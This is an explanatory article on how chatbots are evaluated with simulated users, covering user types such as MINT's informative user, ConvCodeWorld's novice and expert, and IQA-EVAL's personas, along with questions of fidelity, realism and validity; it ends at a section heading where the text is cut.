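# Simulated user types in chatbot evaluation: informative users, experts and other personas

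## Why chatbots are tested with simulated users, and what a user type is

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers and developers use simulated users to see how a chatbot behaves over several messages without recruiting a person for every test. The tester usually gives the simulated user a persona, which is a description of whom to play, such as a patient with no medical training or an airline customer in a hurry. A user type is a group of users who share a trait that matters to the test, such as expertise or willingness to give feedback. Many personas can belong to the same type.

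### What a single question leaves out

Most tests of language models consist of single questions with known answers. These tests are cheap and anyone can rerun them, but each question is complete from the start, whereas people often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how this affects performance. The study took instructions from existing tests, including maths problems, programming tasks and database queries, and split each one into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, the average score was about 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it received the instruction in pieces. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on that first attempt even after receiving better information.

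Newer models still perform worse this way, though the size of the drop varies. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), the user revises details and switches tasks as well as revealing information. After six such changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% on a set of software repairs. Training can close much of the gap. Small models trained with the method in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. A test made of complete questions cannot show which models still have this weakness.

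With real people the gap can be far wider. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked them to work out, with a chatbot's help, what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the full text of the scenarios, the three models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition that participants then left out of their final answer. Models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions predicted these results poorly. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below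 20% on the scenarios.

Testing with people every time would be slow and laborious. The study by Bean and colleagues, for example, required 1,298 participants, seven doctors to write and review the scenarios, three pilot studies and nearly eight weeks of data collection in 2024. The researchers also had to replace 98 participants because of a technical fault. Participants were paid £2.25 each, which is unlikely to have been the main expense. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, newer models had overtaken the ones in the study.

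Such a study is also hard to repeat, because the same people cannot use a second chatbot as though they had never used the first. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems on the Web*, place simulation between fixed test sets, which anyone can repeat but which leave out the user, and studies with people, which capture real behaviour but cannot be reproduced exactly. They want developers to use simulation to select the best candidates and then test those with real users.

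### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a chatbot helps with bicycle repairs. The tester writes down one set of facts: the back wheel scrapes against a brake pad, and the noise began yesterday, after the rider took the wheel out to mend a puncture. The rider's goal is to stop the scraping. The tester gives the cause, a wheel sitting slightly crooked in the frame, only to the judge, which is the person, model or program that will score the conversation.

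Two personas share these facts. One is a beginner who does not know the names of the parts and sees no link between the puncture and the noise. The other is an expert who has repaired bicycles for years. The tester puts one persona, the facts and the goal into a language model's instructions, and the model writes the opening message. The beginner might write that the back wheel is making a horrible noise and ask whether it is safe to ride. The expert might write that the left pad has been rubbing since yesterday's puncture repair and that the brake is centred, then ask what to check next.

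After the chatbot replies, a program passes the reply to the simulated user, which writes its next message based on the whole conversation so far. A good chatbot can suggest reseating the wheel to the expert straight away, but it has to ask the beginner whether anything has changed recently, because the beginner won't mention the puncture otherwise. A chatbot that answers every message with instructions for adjusting the brake may never find the cause, and testing with only expert users could easily fail to reveal this problem.

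The loop runs until a stopping rule applies. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated conversations in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They made each prompted simulated user continue to the fourth turn, then allowed it to end the conversation, and cut off any conversation still running after the tenth. Laban and Hayashi stopped once the chatbot had given a correct answer or the simulated user had nothing left to reveal. The stopping rule can change a chatbot's score. Under a ten-turn limit, a chatbot that needs eleven turns to find the crooked wheel fails, even if a real beginner would have continued.

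The judge then scores the transcript. A simple program could check whether the chatbot advised reseating the wheel. Judging whether a beginner could have followed the advice is harder, so testers use a human reader or another language model for that.

Getting a chat model to write as a user takes some care, since it usually writes the assistant's messages. Liu and colleagues found that GPT models stayed in the user role better when the labels in the conversation history were swapped, so that the simulated user's earlier messages were labeled as the assistant's.

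### From probability tables to prompts

The idea is much older than today's chatbots. Balog and Zhai trace it in information retrieval to 1973, when Cooper used synthetic queries and documents to study how the form of a query affected the number of documents a system found. In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed testing spoken dialogue systems with a statistical user. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young describe the design in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005). The probability of each user action depends only on the system's last action, written P(a_u | a_s). The actions are abstract, such as "provide departure city", so the simulator never has to produce a sentence. It also has no lasting goal, so a reply can fit the previous question but make no sense in the conversation as a whole. Simulated users of this family could go on for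 a long time, changing their minds or repeating themselves.

Some early simulators already represented different kinds of user. Schatzmann and his co-authors describe work from 2001 in which Lin and Lee used fixed rules to find out which dialogue strategies suited which patterns of response. Schatzmann's group thought rules were adequate for that purpose but preferred probabilistic models for imitating real behaviour. The group also wanted a simulator to reproduce the variety of a whole population of users, but none of the techniques they tested did this.

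*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated user with a goal and a stack of things still to say. The goal consists of the constraints the user insists on and the information the user wants. In the worked example, the user is looking for a bar in the centre of town that serves beer, and wants its name, address and phone number. When the system mishears, offers a wine bar and asks about price, the simulator puts the answer "cheap" on the stack and a correction about the beer on top, so it makes the correction first and gives the price a turn later. The researchers set the probabilities by hand and used the simulator to train a dialogue system, typically running 60,000 simulated conversations. Forty people then held 160 conversations with the trained system, and 145 of these ended with a suitable venue.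 The simulator was good enough to train a working system, but that is a lower standard than behaving like those forty people.

Later simulators learned from large collections of annotated dialogues. Prompted language models removed most of the work of preparing these, since a tester could describe the user in ordinary prose. But they also introduced new problems. *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024) lists invented details, repetition and unfinished goals among them.

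*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern that many prompted simulations now resemble. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The chatbot plays a customer service agent, with a written company policy and software tools for looking up and changing records. A language model plays the customer from an instruction that the chatbot never sees. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief.

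The customer sees the chatbot's messages but not its use of the tools. The conversation ends when the customer produces a stop signal, and the chatbot may take at most 30 actions. The researchers revised each instruction until only one final state of the database could be correct, so a program can score the task without human judgement. The task counts as a success only if the database ends in that state and the chatbot gave the customer any required information, such as the two amounts for Mei Davis.

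The simulated customer's wording varies from run to run, so repeating a task also tests how consistent a chatbot is. Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the probability that a chatbot succeeds in all k separate attempts at a task. GPT-4o, the best model they tried, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. A retail conversation cost about 61 cents in model fees, including 23 cents for simulating the customer.

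Mei Davis has a mood and a manner, but the benchmark does not compare her with a cheerful or talkative customer who has the same problem. Other designs, such as MINT with its "informative user" and IQA-EVAL with its "expert", focus on the kind of user.

### A condition in an experiment, or a stand-in for people

Testers use simulated user types for two purposes. In one, the type is a condition in an experiment. The tester keeps the task and the chatbot the same, changes the user, and learns about the chatbot from any difference in the outcome. Laban and Hayashi describe their own work this way. They write that their conversations are not representative of those between people and AI, and they present the simulation as a way to study how models behave. Besides sending the pieces of an instruction one at a time, they sent all of them together in a bulleted list, which separates the effect of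 slow disclosure from the effect of rewording. An experiment of this kind can establish that a chatbot does worse when users hold information back, but other evidence is needed to show how many users do so.

In the other use, simulated users stand in for real people and the result is a claim about those people, so the simulated users need to agree with them. *PRISM-X* (2026) ran a simulated experiment alongside a human one. Each simulated user received a participant's demographic details and self-written description of their values. In one version, the simulated users ranked the four conversations the participant had held with different models. In the other, they held four conversations of their own and ranked those. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) has since run the full τ-bench procedure with 451 human participants.

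Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, connect the two uses with two terms from experimental science. A study has internal validity if the difference between its conditions really comes from what the experimenter changed, and external validity if the result carries over to people outside the study. Lin and colleagues show why giving exactly the same persona to both conditions may not secure internal validity. For example, two fitness chatbots might each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One chatbot discusses exercise in technical terms, and the language model, filling in what the persona leaves open, begins to write like a serious athlete. With the plainer chatbot, it writes like someone who rarely exercises. If the second simulated man reports being happier, the plainer chatbot may be better, or he may be easier to please.

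In their notation, L is the traits given in the persona, X is everything about the user, and A is the chatbot version. In a randomised experiment with people, the users in both groups come from the same distribution, P(X | L). Simulated users come from P(X | A, L), which can differ between chatbot versions. To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about traits that a chatbot could not have changed, such as race, and compare the answers across conditions. They found signs of drift in several model families.

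A common defence of simulation, made by Balog and Zhai, is that a simulator need not be perfect for comparing systems, as long as it ranks the better one higher. That holds if the simulator's errors affect both systems equally, but drift may affect one more than the other.

### Persona fidelity and realism

Persona fidelity is how well a simulated user keeps to its assigned persona and facts. A tester can check it by comparing a conversation with the instructions. Realism is how closely simulated users, as a group, behave like real users in the same situation. Checking it requires conversations with real people. Liu and colleagues insist on looking at whole sets of conversations, because each one may seem plausible alone while the set lacks the range of moods, mistakes and complaints found among real users.

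The medical study shows how a simulated user can follow its instructions (fidelity) without behaving like a real person (realism). Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They instructed it to have no medical knowledge, invent no symptoms, use everyday language and keep its messages fairly short. A model could do all of this in every conversation and still be a poor guide to the public, because the instructions didn't specify which symptom a worried person forgets to mention. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants. Their choices about care were also oddly uniform. Each of the ten scenarios ran ten times with each of the three chatbots, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never.

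Realism is also possible without fidelity. If the bicycle tester asks for a hundred beginners but the language model often fails to follow the instruction, the result could be a mixture of beginners, competent riders and a few mechanics. The mixture might match the customers of a real repair shop rather well, but it would be useless for testing how the chatbot treats beginners, because nobody could tell which conversations had a beginner in them.

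How much of each property a test needs depends on its purpose. In τ-bench, fidelity to the facts is essential because if Mei Davis accepts the wrong exchange, the database ends in the wrong state and the chatbot may be blamed. Yao and colleagues read samples of failed airline conversations and traced between 2% and 4% of the failures to the simulated customer. Realism matters less there, as long as nobody uses the score to predict how real customers would fare. *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development* (Ai, 2009) similarly found that, for the older systems, a simulated user did not always have to behave realistically to be useful for training a dialogue strategy.

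## The informative user: measuring what a chatbot gains from feedback

The MINT benchmark measures how much better a chatbot performs when the user gives useful feedback. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it around two simulated users and published the final version in 2024. The lazy user says at most that an answer is wrong. The informative user comments on the chatbot's work as it goes along. The models in the study are now out of date, so its scores don't help in choosing a chatbot. Its design still matters because later benchmarks have kept much of it, including some easily missed assumptions about users.

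### Two users and 586 tasks

Wang and colleagues began with 29,307 problems from eight existing test sets. They dropped the ones that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns and sampled the rest, which left 586. Of these, 316 are reasoning questions, mostly in maths, and 136 are programming problems. The other 134 take place in a text-only simulation of a house, where the chatbot has to do things like wash a lettuce and put it on the dining table.

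The chatbot has five turns. In each one it can either run Python code and see the output or propose a solution, but it can propose only two solutions in total. With the lazy user, a program compares the first proposed solution with the correct one. If the proposed solution is wrong, the chatbot receives the message "Your answer is wrong" and can try again. With the informative user, the same check runs, but GPT-4 also reads the conversation after each turn and writes a comment, which doesn't use up a turn.

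In one of the published conversations, GPT-3.5 had to find the product of the three roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0, which is 5. It made a sign error and calculated −5. GPT-4, playing the informative user, praised this result and told GPT-3.5 to submit it. The automatic check rejected the answer, which used up one of GPT-3.5's two attempts. In its next comment, GPT-4 wrote out the formula with the right numbers in place, leaving only the arithmetic, and GPT-3.5 solved the problem. GPT-4 still misdiagnosed the error, blaming the formula instead of the wrong number GPT-3.5 had put into it.

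The feedback gain is the success rate with the informative user minus the success rate with the lazy user:

Δ_feedback = SR₅(with feedback) − SR₅(without feedback)

SR₅ is the percentage of tasks the chatbot solves within five turns. GPT-3.5 solved 36.2% with the lazy user and 51.4% with the informative one, a gain of 15.2 points. Both users allow the same number of turns and attempts, so the gain cannot come from a second try alone.

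### Whose gain is it?

The 16 open models gained between 1.7 and 17.2 points, and the commercial models other than GPT-4 gained between 6.5 and 15.2. GPT-4, which received its own comments, fell 0.7 points, from 69.5% to 68.8%. The difference is four tasks, which is too few to show that the comments did any harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

Simple subtraction can mislead when chatbots start from very different levels, because a chatbot that already solves most tasks has little room to improve. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) also reports a normalised gain, which divides the improvement by the share of tasks the chatbot failed at first. The same correction changes the ranking of chatbots in MINT. A small CodeLLaMA model gained the most, 17.2 points, but it had solved only 8.7% of tasks with the lazy user, so its normalised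 gain was about 19%. GPT-3.5 gained fewer points, but its normalised gain was about 24%.

The gain also depends on which model gives the feedback. Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the chatbot and tested seven models as the feedback-giver. GPT-4's comments raised the success rate by 15.2 points, while those of Llama-2-70B-chat lowered it by 14.0. A version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window lowered the rate by 10.4 points, even though it was slightly better at the tasks than the chatbot it was advising. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, the worst of the seven at solving the tasks, raised the rate by 3.2 points. With 586 tasks, a single success rate has a standard error of about two points, so the small effects may be due to chance, but the 29-point difference between GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat is not. The 15.2-point gain is therefore specific to GPT-3.5 paired with GPT-4, and upgrading the model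 behind the simulated user can change every chatbot's result even if the chatbots stay the same.

In a larger experiment, Cupiał and colleagues had 13 open models, from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, play both chatbot and feedback-giver in every combination, on maths, programming, language puzzles and visual puzzles. Depending on the test, the chatbot explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and the feedback-giver only 1% to 12%. This is compatible with the earlier result, because models of such different sizes differ most in whether they can use feedback at all, while the gap between the best and worst feedback-giver for any one chatbot can still be substantial. Skill at the task was again a poor guide to skill at giving feedback. In 29% to 41% of the comparisons between two feedback-givers, the one that solved fewer problems on its first attempt produced the better conversations.

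### A comment after every step

MINT's informative user gives feedback on every turn. To test how much this matters, Wang and colleagues varied the feedback while keeping GPT-3.5 as the chatbot and GPT-4 as the source of feedback. All figures are percentage-point gains over the lazy user.

| Feedback from GPT-4 | Reasoning | Household tasks | Programming | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment at every step | +13.44 | +24.63 | +9.56 | +15.09 |
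| Written comment only on proposed solutions | +5.31 | +4.48 | +0.74 | +4.07 |
| Only "good" or "bad", at every step | +2.19 | +5.97 | +0.74 | +2.71 |
| Written comment at every step, with the correct solution shown to GPT-4 | +16.87 | −8.95 | +18.38 | +11.36 |

When GPT-4 comments only on proposed solutions, the gain falls by 11.02 of its 15.09 points, so 73% of it depends on comments on the intermediate steps as well. For programming the figure is 92%. To give such comments, a user has to read each piece of code the chatbot runs, notice what is wrong with it and write a useful remark before the chatbot has offered an answer. Later comparisons with real conversations show that few real users give nearly this much feedback. A helpful person who waits for the answer and then explains what is wrong with it is closer to the second row, where the gain is about a quarter as large.

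The content of the comments matters as well as their frequency. A bare "good" or "bad" at every step keeps only 18% of the gain.

Showing GPT-4 the correct solution nearly doubled the gain in programming and helped a little with reasoning, but it turned a large gain into a loss in the household tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because household tasks can be done in many ways. The correct solution records only one of them, and the mismatch may have confused GPT-4 when the chatbot took a different route. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern, since a maths question usually has one right answer however the chatbot reaches it.

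### What the two users know

The lazy user always recognises a wrong answer, because a program checks each answer against the correct one. Wang and colleagues have in mind problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. A cyclist with a scraping brake can easily check a suggested fix, since the noise either stops or continues. Someone who asks a chatbot for the product of three roots usually can't check the answer, and might well accept −5. A user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would do worse than the lazy user, which is therefore a fairly demanding baseline. The feedback gain leaves out the benefit of reliably knowing whether an answer is right.

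The informative user is an odd sort of user in other ways. Its prompt tells GPT-4 that it is "an expert tasked with evaluating and providing feedback" on an assistant's performance. It asks for concise, constructive comments that guide the assistant towards the answer, as a teacher would, without giving the answer away. By default the space for the correct solution contains the words "NOT GIVEN", so the expert knows only what GPT-4 can work out. The prompt contains no personal goal, no background and nothing the expert is supposed not to understand. Many of the comments speak of "the assistant" in the third person, which makes them read more like a marker's notes than a message from somebody who needs help. (The expert persona in IQA-EVAL is quite different, since it asks the chatbot questions.)

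MINT also labels every comment "Expert feedback", which could make the chatbot more willing to change its answer than if the same words came from an unnamed user. Because no comment appears without the label, the results cannot separate its effect from that of the advice itself.

### Checking the feedback against people

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with human ones. They took 113 conversations in which the chatbot had not succeeded on the first turn and cut each off at a random point. Two annotators divided the conversations between them and wrote one piece of feedback for each, as if talking to ChatGPT, taking 96 seconds per comment on average. Two other annotators judged GPT-4's comment more helpful than the human one in 54.9% of cases and equally helpful in 36.3%. When GPT-3.5 continued the conversations from the points where they had been cut off, it succeeded in 33.6%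 of cases with GPT-4's comment and 32.7% with the human one, a difference of one conversation.

This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could write feedback as useful as a paid annotator's, but weaker evidence about users. The researchers report no run in which GPT-3.5 continued without any comment, so the results don't show how much either kind of feedback helped. Each conversation received only one human comment, whereas most of the headline gain depends on repeated comments. The annotators were also writing on request about other people's problems. A person with a real problem might not bother to comment, or might not understand the chatbot's work well enough to say anything useful.

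Simulation is still attractive because it is cheap. Evaluating one chatbot with MINT cost about $100, roughly 7% of what human feedback would have cost.

### Novices and experts in ConvCodeWorld

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adds a novice to the range of simulated users between one who only says "wrong" and one who corrects every step. The benchmark contains 1,140 Python problems and allows up to ten rounds of feedback. The chatbot always receives compiler messages. Nine conditions combine three levels of test results (none, some or all of the tests its code must pass) with three levels of comment (none, or one from GPT-4o playing either a novice or an expert).

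Han and colleagues set the level of expertise mainly by controlling what GPT-4o can see. The novice restates the error messages and sometimes adds a guess. In one example it pastes in an error and says the list seems to be in descending order when it should be ascending. The expert sees the chatbot's code next to a correct program and explains where the two differ. In the prompt, the researchers instruct it not to write corrected code or reveal that it has the correct program.

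The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the chatbots solved.

| Chatbot | No feedback | All test results | Test results and novice | Test results and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.4 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 40.0 | 51.8 | 83.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 55.2 |

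The novice restates the test results in plain words without adding information. This raised the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o by only two points, evidently because they could already interpret the results, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by almost 12. Without test results, the novice made practically no difference to any chatbot, since most of the code already compiled and there was no error to describe. The best chatbot also depends on the user, as GPT-4o ranks first without feedback but below both GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B with an expert's help.

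The expert's advantage is hard to interpret because the simulated expert sees the correct program, which a human expert normally wouldn't have. The comparison between novice and expert therefore mixes skill with access to the answer. Han and colleagues looked for leaks of the correct program by counting how often the feedback mentioned "ground truth code". GPT-4o did so in 2.5% of cases, against 51.1% for GPT-4. But feedback can give away the answer without using that phrase, and one comment that they present as acceptable includes the corrected function call with all its arguments. More reassuringly, after one round of expert comments GPT-4 solved 70.0% of the problems, well short of the 97.9% it solved when it could read the correct program.

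Two people also rated the simulated expert's comments alongside feedback that real users had written to ChatGPT. They found 55% of the simulated comments helpful, compared with 35% of the real ones, and thought that 25% of the simulated comments and 30% of the real ones resembled what an expert programmer would write. One reason for the difference in helpfulness may be that real users have wishes of their own, which a simulated expert that works by comparing two programs does not. In one real comment shown on the rating screen, a user who wants a script that watches for theatre tickets points out that the logic is backwards, changes the request slightly and asks the chatbot to leave out its explanations, adding "I know what I'm doing".

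Han and colleagues also offer a cheaper version of the test in which the user's comments are fixed in advance. Each chatbot receives code that CodeLlama-7B wrote and the feedback on it, and has to improve the code. The resulting rankings closely matched those from live conversations, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. But when the code came from GPT-4, one of the correlations fell to 0.17, probably because GPT-4 had left little to fix.

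### Feedback or just another try?

A chatbot that succeeds on its fifth attempt may have learned from four rounds of feedback, or it may have just needed five attempts. Cupiał and colleagues separated the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts by letting some chatbots revise their answers up to ten times without feedback. On olympiad-level maths problems, revision without feedback raised the average success rate by 20.7 points. The gain was 24.7 points when a chatbot wrote its own feedback and 36.9 when the best available model provided it. Across the four tests, revision without feedback accounted for 43% to 56% of the largest gain. These shares are conservative estimates because the researchers picked the best feedback-giver for each chatbot after seeing the results.

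*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with 16 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The common measure Pass@K gives a model K independent attempts at a task and counts a success if any of them works. Seq@K also allows K attempts, but the model sees its earlier attempts and receives feedback after each failure. The models that gained most from independent attempts were not the ones that gained most from feedback, and the correlation between the two gains was −0.08 across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Feedback widened the gap between the best and worst models from 10.8 points to 51.7 on one set of programming problems, but narrowed it from 33.3 points to 6.7 on a test of following complicated instructions.

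In one of their experiments, written criticism did much better than starting again only when the critic had seen the marking criteria. The researchers gave five models tasks that call for specialist knowledge and measured the share of requirements missed on the first attempt that were met on a later one. Independent attempts met 36.5% of them. Models told only that they had failed met 34.4%, and those given written criticism from a model that had not seen the criteria met 36.8%. When the critic had seen the criteria, the figure was 73.8%.

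Users can help a chatbot without being unrealistically well informed, because people often know what they want. The cyclist can say that the brake is still scraping, or that the repair must not need special tools, without knowing that the wheel is crooked. The simulated user in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, similarly knows what the software should do and can pass on details from the original fault report. When the researchers made the user unavailable after the first message, the agents' success rates fell significantly.

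Some benchmarks give the model that provides feedback the solution as well as the requirements. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, by Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, divides each of 55 programming tasks into requirements that build on one another. A requirement counts only if the chatbot has also met those it depends on, and the score before feedback can be compared with the score after it. The feedback comes from an "interviewer" model that sees a reference solution and is supposed to give minimal hints. One published hint mentions the reference solution and names the function to call, the dataset to load and the exact configuration to use, so a user who knew enough to write it could have written the line of code themselves.

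Marking criteria can also lead a simulated user to make requests that no real user would. In an example from Yen and colleagues, the chatbot plays a strength coach for women, and a member of a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The chatbot correctly refuses. The simulated user then complains that the refusal doesn't explicitly give their gender as the reason. A real person who wanted the plan is unlikely to ask for a better refusal. Scores from conversations like this one still measure whether a model can act on a correction, but the simulated user is correcting it as an examiner would.

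### When good feedback fails

Even good feedback doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models failed to make full use of feedback even when the feedback-giver had nearly complete correct answers. The researchers ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the questions as explanations. The problem persists in newer models. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 842 revisions and found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its code unchanged in 48% of its revisions. Some revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed because the model broke something that had worked before.

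A low feedback gain can mean that the user's comments were poor, that the chatbot ignored them, or that it fixed one problem but introduced another. A tester has to read some of the conversations to find out which happened.

Developers can train models to use feedback better. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths conversations with a teacher model. The trained model also made better use of a teacher's comments on programming problems and puzzles, which were not part of this training. Such improvements don't always carry over to a different kind of user. Han and colleagues tested a 33-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it on test results combined with novice-style comments. With a simulated novice, it did slightly better than the model it was based on, but with a simulated expert and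 no test results, it solved fewer problems (81.4%, compared with 85.4%).

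## The expert user: asking questions and grading the help received

MINT's informative user corrects a chatbot's work. In *IQA-EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the simulated user instead asks the chatbot for help with a multiple-choice question. The same language model that plays the user then rates how helpful and how fluent the chatbot was. With an expert persona, its ratings agreed better with those of real people, but with two of the three chatbots, the number of questions it asked moved further from the number people asked.

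### Asking, then grading

In the first stage, the model simulating the user is told that it is "mimicking a human" and given a question with four options, such as what share of people thought Nixon should be removed from office before he resigned. It can ask the chatbot one sub-question per turn. Because the chatbot sees only the latest message, the model is instructed to include all the necessary information, such as the original question and its options. When the model is ready, it states its answer and the conversation ends.

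In the second stage, the model reads the question, the correct answer, the conversation and the answer the simulated user chose, then scores the chatbot's fluency and helpfulness from 1 to 5. Fluency is how clear the chatbot's responses were, and helpfulness is how useful it was to have the chatbot compared with not having it. Li and colleagues also count the questions asked and the correct answers given, which requires no judgement.

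The human data come from Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They recruited 342 crowdworkers for a quiz of ten questions, drawn from a pool of 30, plus an attention-check question. Each person answered half the questions with help from one of four language models and half alone, then rated the model once at the end.

Li and colleagues used the results for three of these models, TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci, all variants of GPT-3. They describe the dataset as 3,641 interactions from 331 annotators. That is exactly 11 per person, and the quiz had 11 questions, so the total seems to include questions that people answered without help. There were far fewer simulated conversations. Every average reported for the simulated user without a persona is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that it had one conversation with each chatbot for each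 question in the pool.

### Four personas from a survey

Li and colleagues defined four personas. Each changes the instructions for asking and for grading.

| Persona | Whom the simulated user plays | What the judge expects of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | A knowledgeable person who learns new concepts quickly | Straightforward, informative, in-depth answers |
| Critical-Thinker | Someone who prefers critical information to redundant or detailed responses | Clear, precise information that helps the user work out the answer |
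| Adaptability-Seeker | Someone who wants to be understood even when a question is imprecise | An understanding of the user's questions, with related options |
| Clarity-Seeker | Someone who prefers clear explanations | Precise information that is not vague |

Li and colleagues say they changed only the first sentence of the questioning prompt. For the Expert, it becomes "You are mimicking a knowledgeable human who can quickly understand new concepts." The prompt supplies no extra facts, so the model has no more information than it had before. The simulated expert in ConvCodeWorld, by contrast, has access to a correct program.

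The personas are based on crowdworkers' answers to a survey that was not designed for creating personas. None of the survey questions that Lee and colleagues list for the quiz is about how much people knew or what style of answer they preferred. The crowdworkers rated the chatbot's fluency, helpfulness and ease of use, then explained in their own words why it had helped and whether they had changed how they used it. Someone had to infer from these answers who counted as an expert.

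The result reported for each persona is also a blend. Li and colleagues estimated what share of the crowd fitted the persona, gave it to that share of the simulated users and left the rest without one. (They also tried other shares of experts, which lowered the agreement with people.)

### Better ratings, fewer questions

The table shows the overall correlation between simulated and human ratings, and the average number of questions asked per quiz question. GPT-3.5 serves as both the user and the judge.

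| User | Correlation with human ratings | Questions to TextDavinci | Questions to TextBabbage | Questions to Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 1.78 | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| No persona | 0.510 | 1.57 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| Expert | 0.670 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 2.20 |
| Adaptability-Seeker | 0.650 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.10 |
| Clarity-Seeker | 0.690 | 1.64 | 2.10 | 2.34 |

The Critical-Thinker's correlation was 0.634, so every persona improved on the neutral user. But the neutral user already asked TextDavinci and TextBabbage too few questions, and the Expert asked them even fewer. The Expert came closer to the human figure only with Davinci, while the Clarity-Seeker came closer with all three chatbots. The correlations don't show this difference, because they are almost equal for the two personas.

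Real people may have needed more questions partly because they had to learn how to use these models. One person using TextBabbage left out the answer options at first and added them after several vague replies. Another found that Davinci responded better to an unfinished sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", than to a question. The simulated user's prompt recommends including the options from the start.

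The simulated user may also know the answer already. When GPT-4 played the user, it answered 87%, 83% and 67% of the questions correctly with the three chatbots, compared with 69%, 52% and 48% for people. It also rated the chatbots as much less helpful than people did (2.10 against 3.52 for Davinci). Li and colleagues attribute the low ratings to inaccurate and repetitive responses. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 needed less help. It also had no experience of working without a chatbot to compare with, whereas people had answered half the quiz alone.

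The correlation can rise while behaviour becomes less realistic because it depends only on the ratings. Li and colleagues use Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x stands for the human ratings, y for the simulated ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages. The number of questions does not appear in the formula. The general level of the ratings does not affect r either, so subtracting half a point from every simulated rating would leave it unchanged.

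People rated the three chatbots 4.60, 3.84 and 3.52 for helpfulness. The neutral user gave them 4.30, 3.87 and 3.93, and the Expert gave them 4.17, 3.08 and 3.12. The Expert's ratings differed from people's by 0.53 points on average, about twice as much as the neutral user's. Yet they correlated better with people's ratings (0.756, up from 0.621), probably because the Expert, like people, separated TextDavinci more sharply from the other two. For fluency, the Expert's ratings were closer to people's as well as better correlated with them. The Expert gave Davinci 3.40, while people gave it 3.22 and the neutral user 3.97.

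This may also explain why the Clarity-Seeker has the highest overall correlation even though the Expert does better on helpfulness and fluency separately. The Expert is harsh about helpfulness but not about fluency, so combining the two sets of ratings would lower its correlation with human ratings. Real experts don't seem to have been harsh. Those whom Li and colleagues classed as experts gave the three chatbots helpfulness ratings of 4.69, 4.00 and 3.73, slightly higher than the ratings from the whole crowd.

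Three chatbots are also very few for testing a method of comparing chatbots. Across their average helpfulness scores, the correlation with people is 0.91 for the neutral user and 0.95 for the Expert, but with only three pairs of averages, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The published correlations are lower and must come from a finer comparison, perhaps of individual conversations, which provides more data but still covers only three chatbots. If each correlation rests on about 90 conversations, its standard error is roughly 0.05 to 0.08, so the differences among the four personas could easily be due to chance.

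### One persona, two jobs

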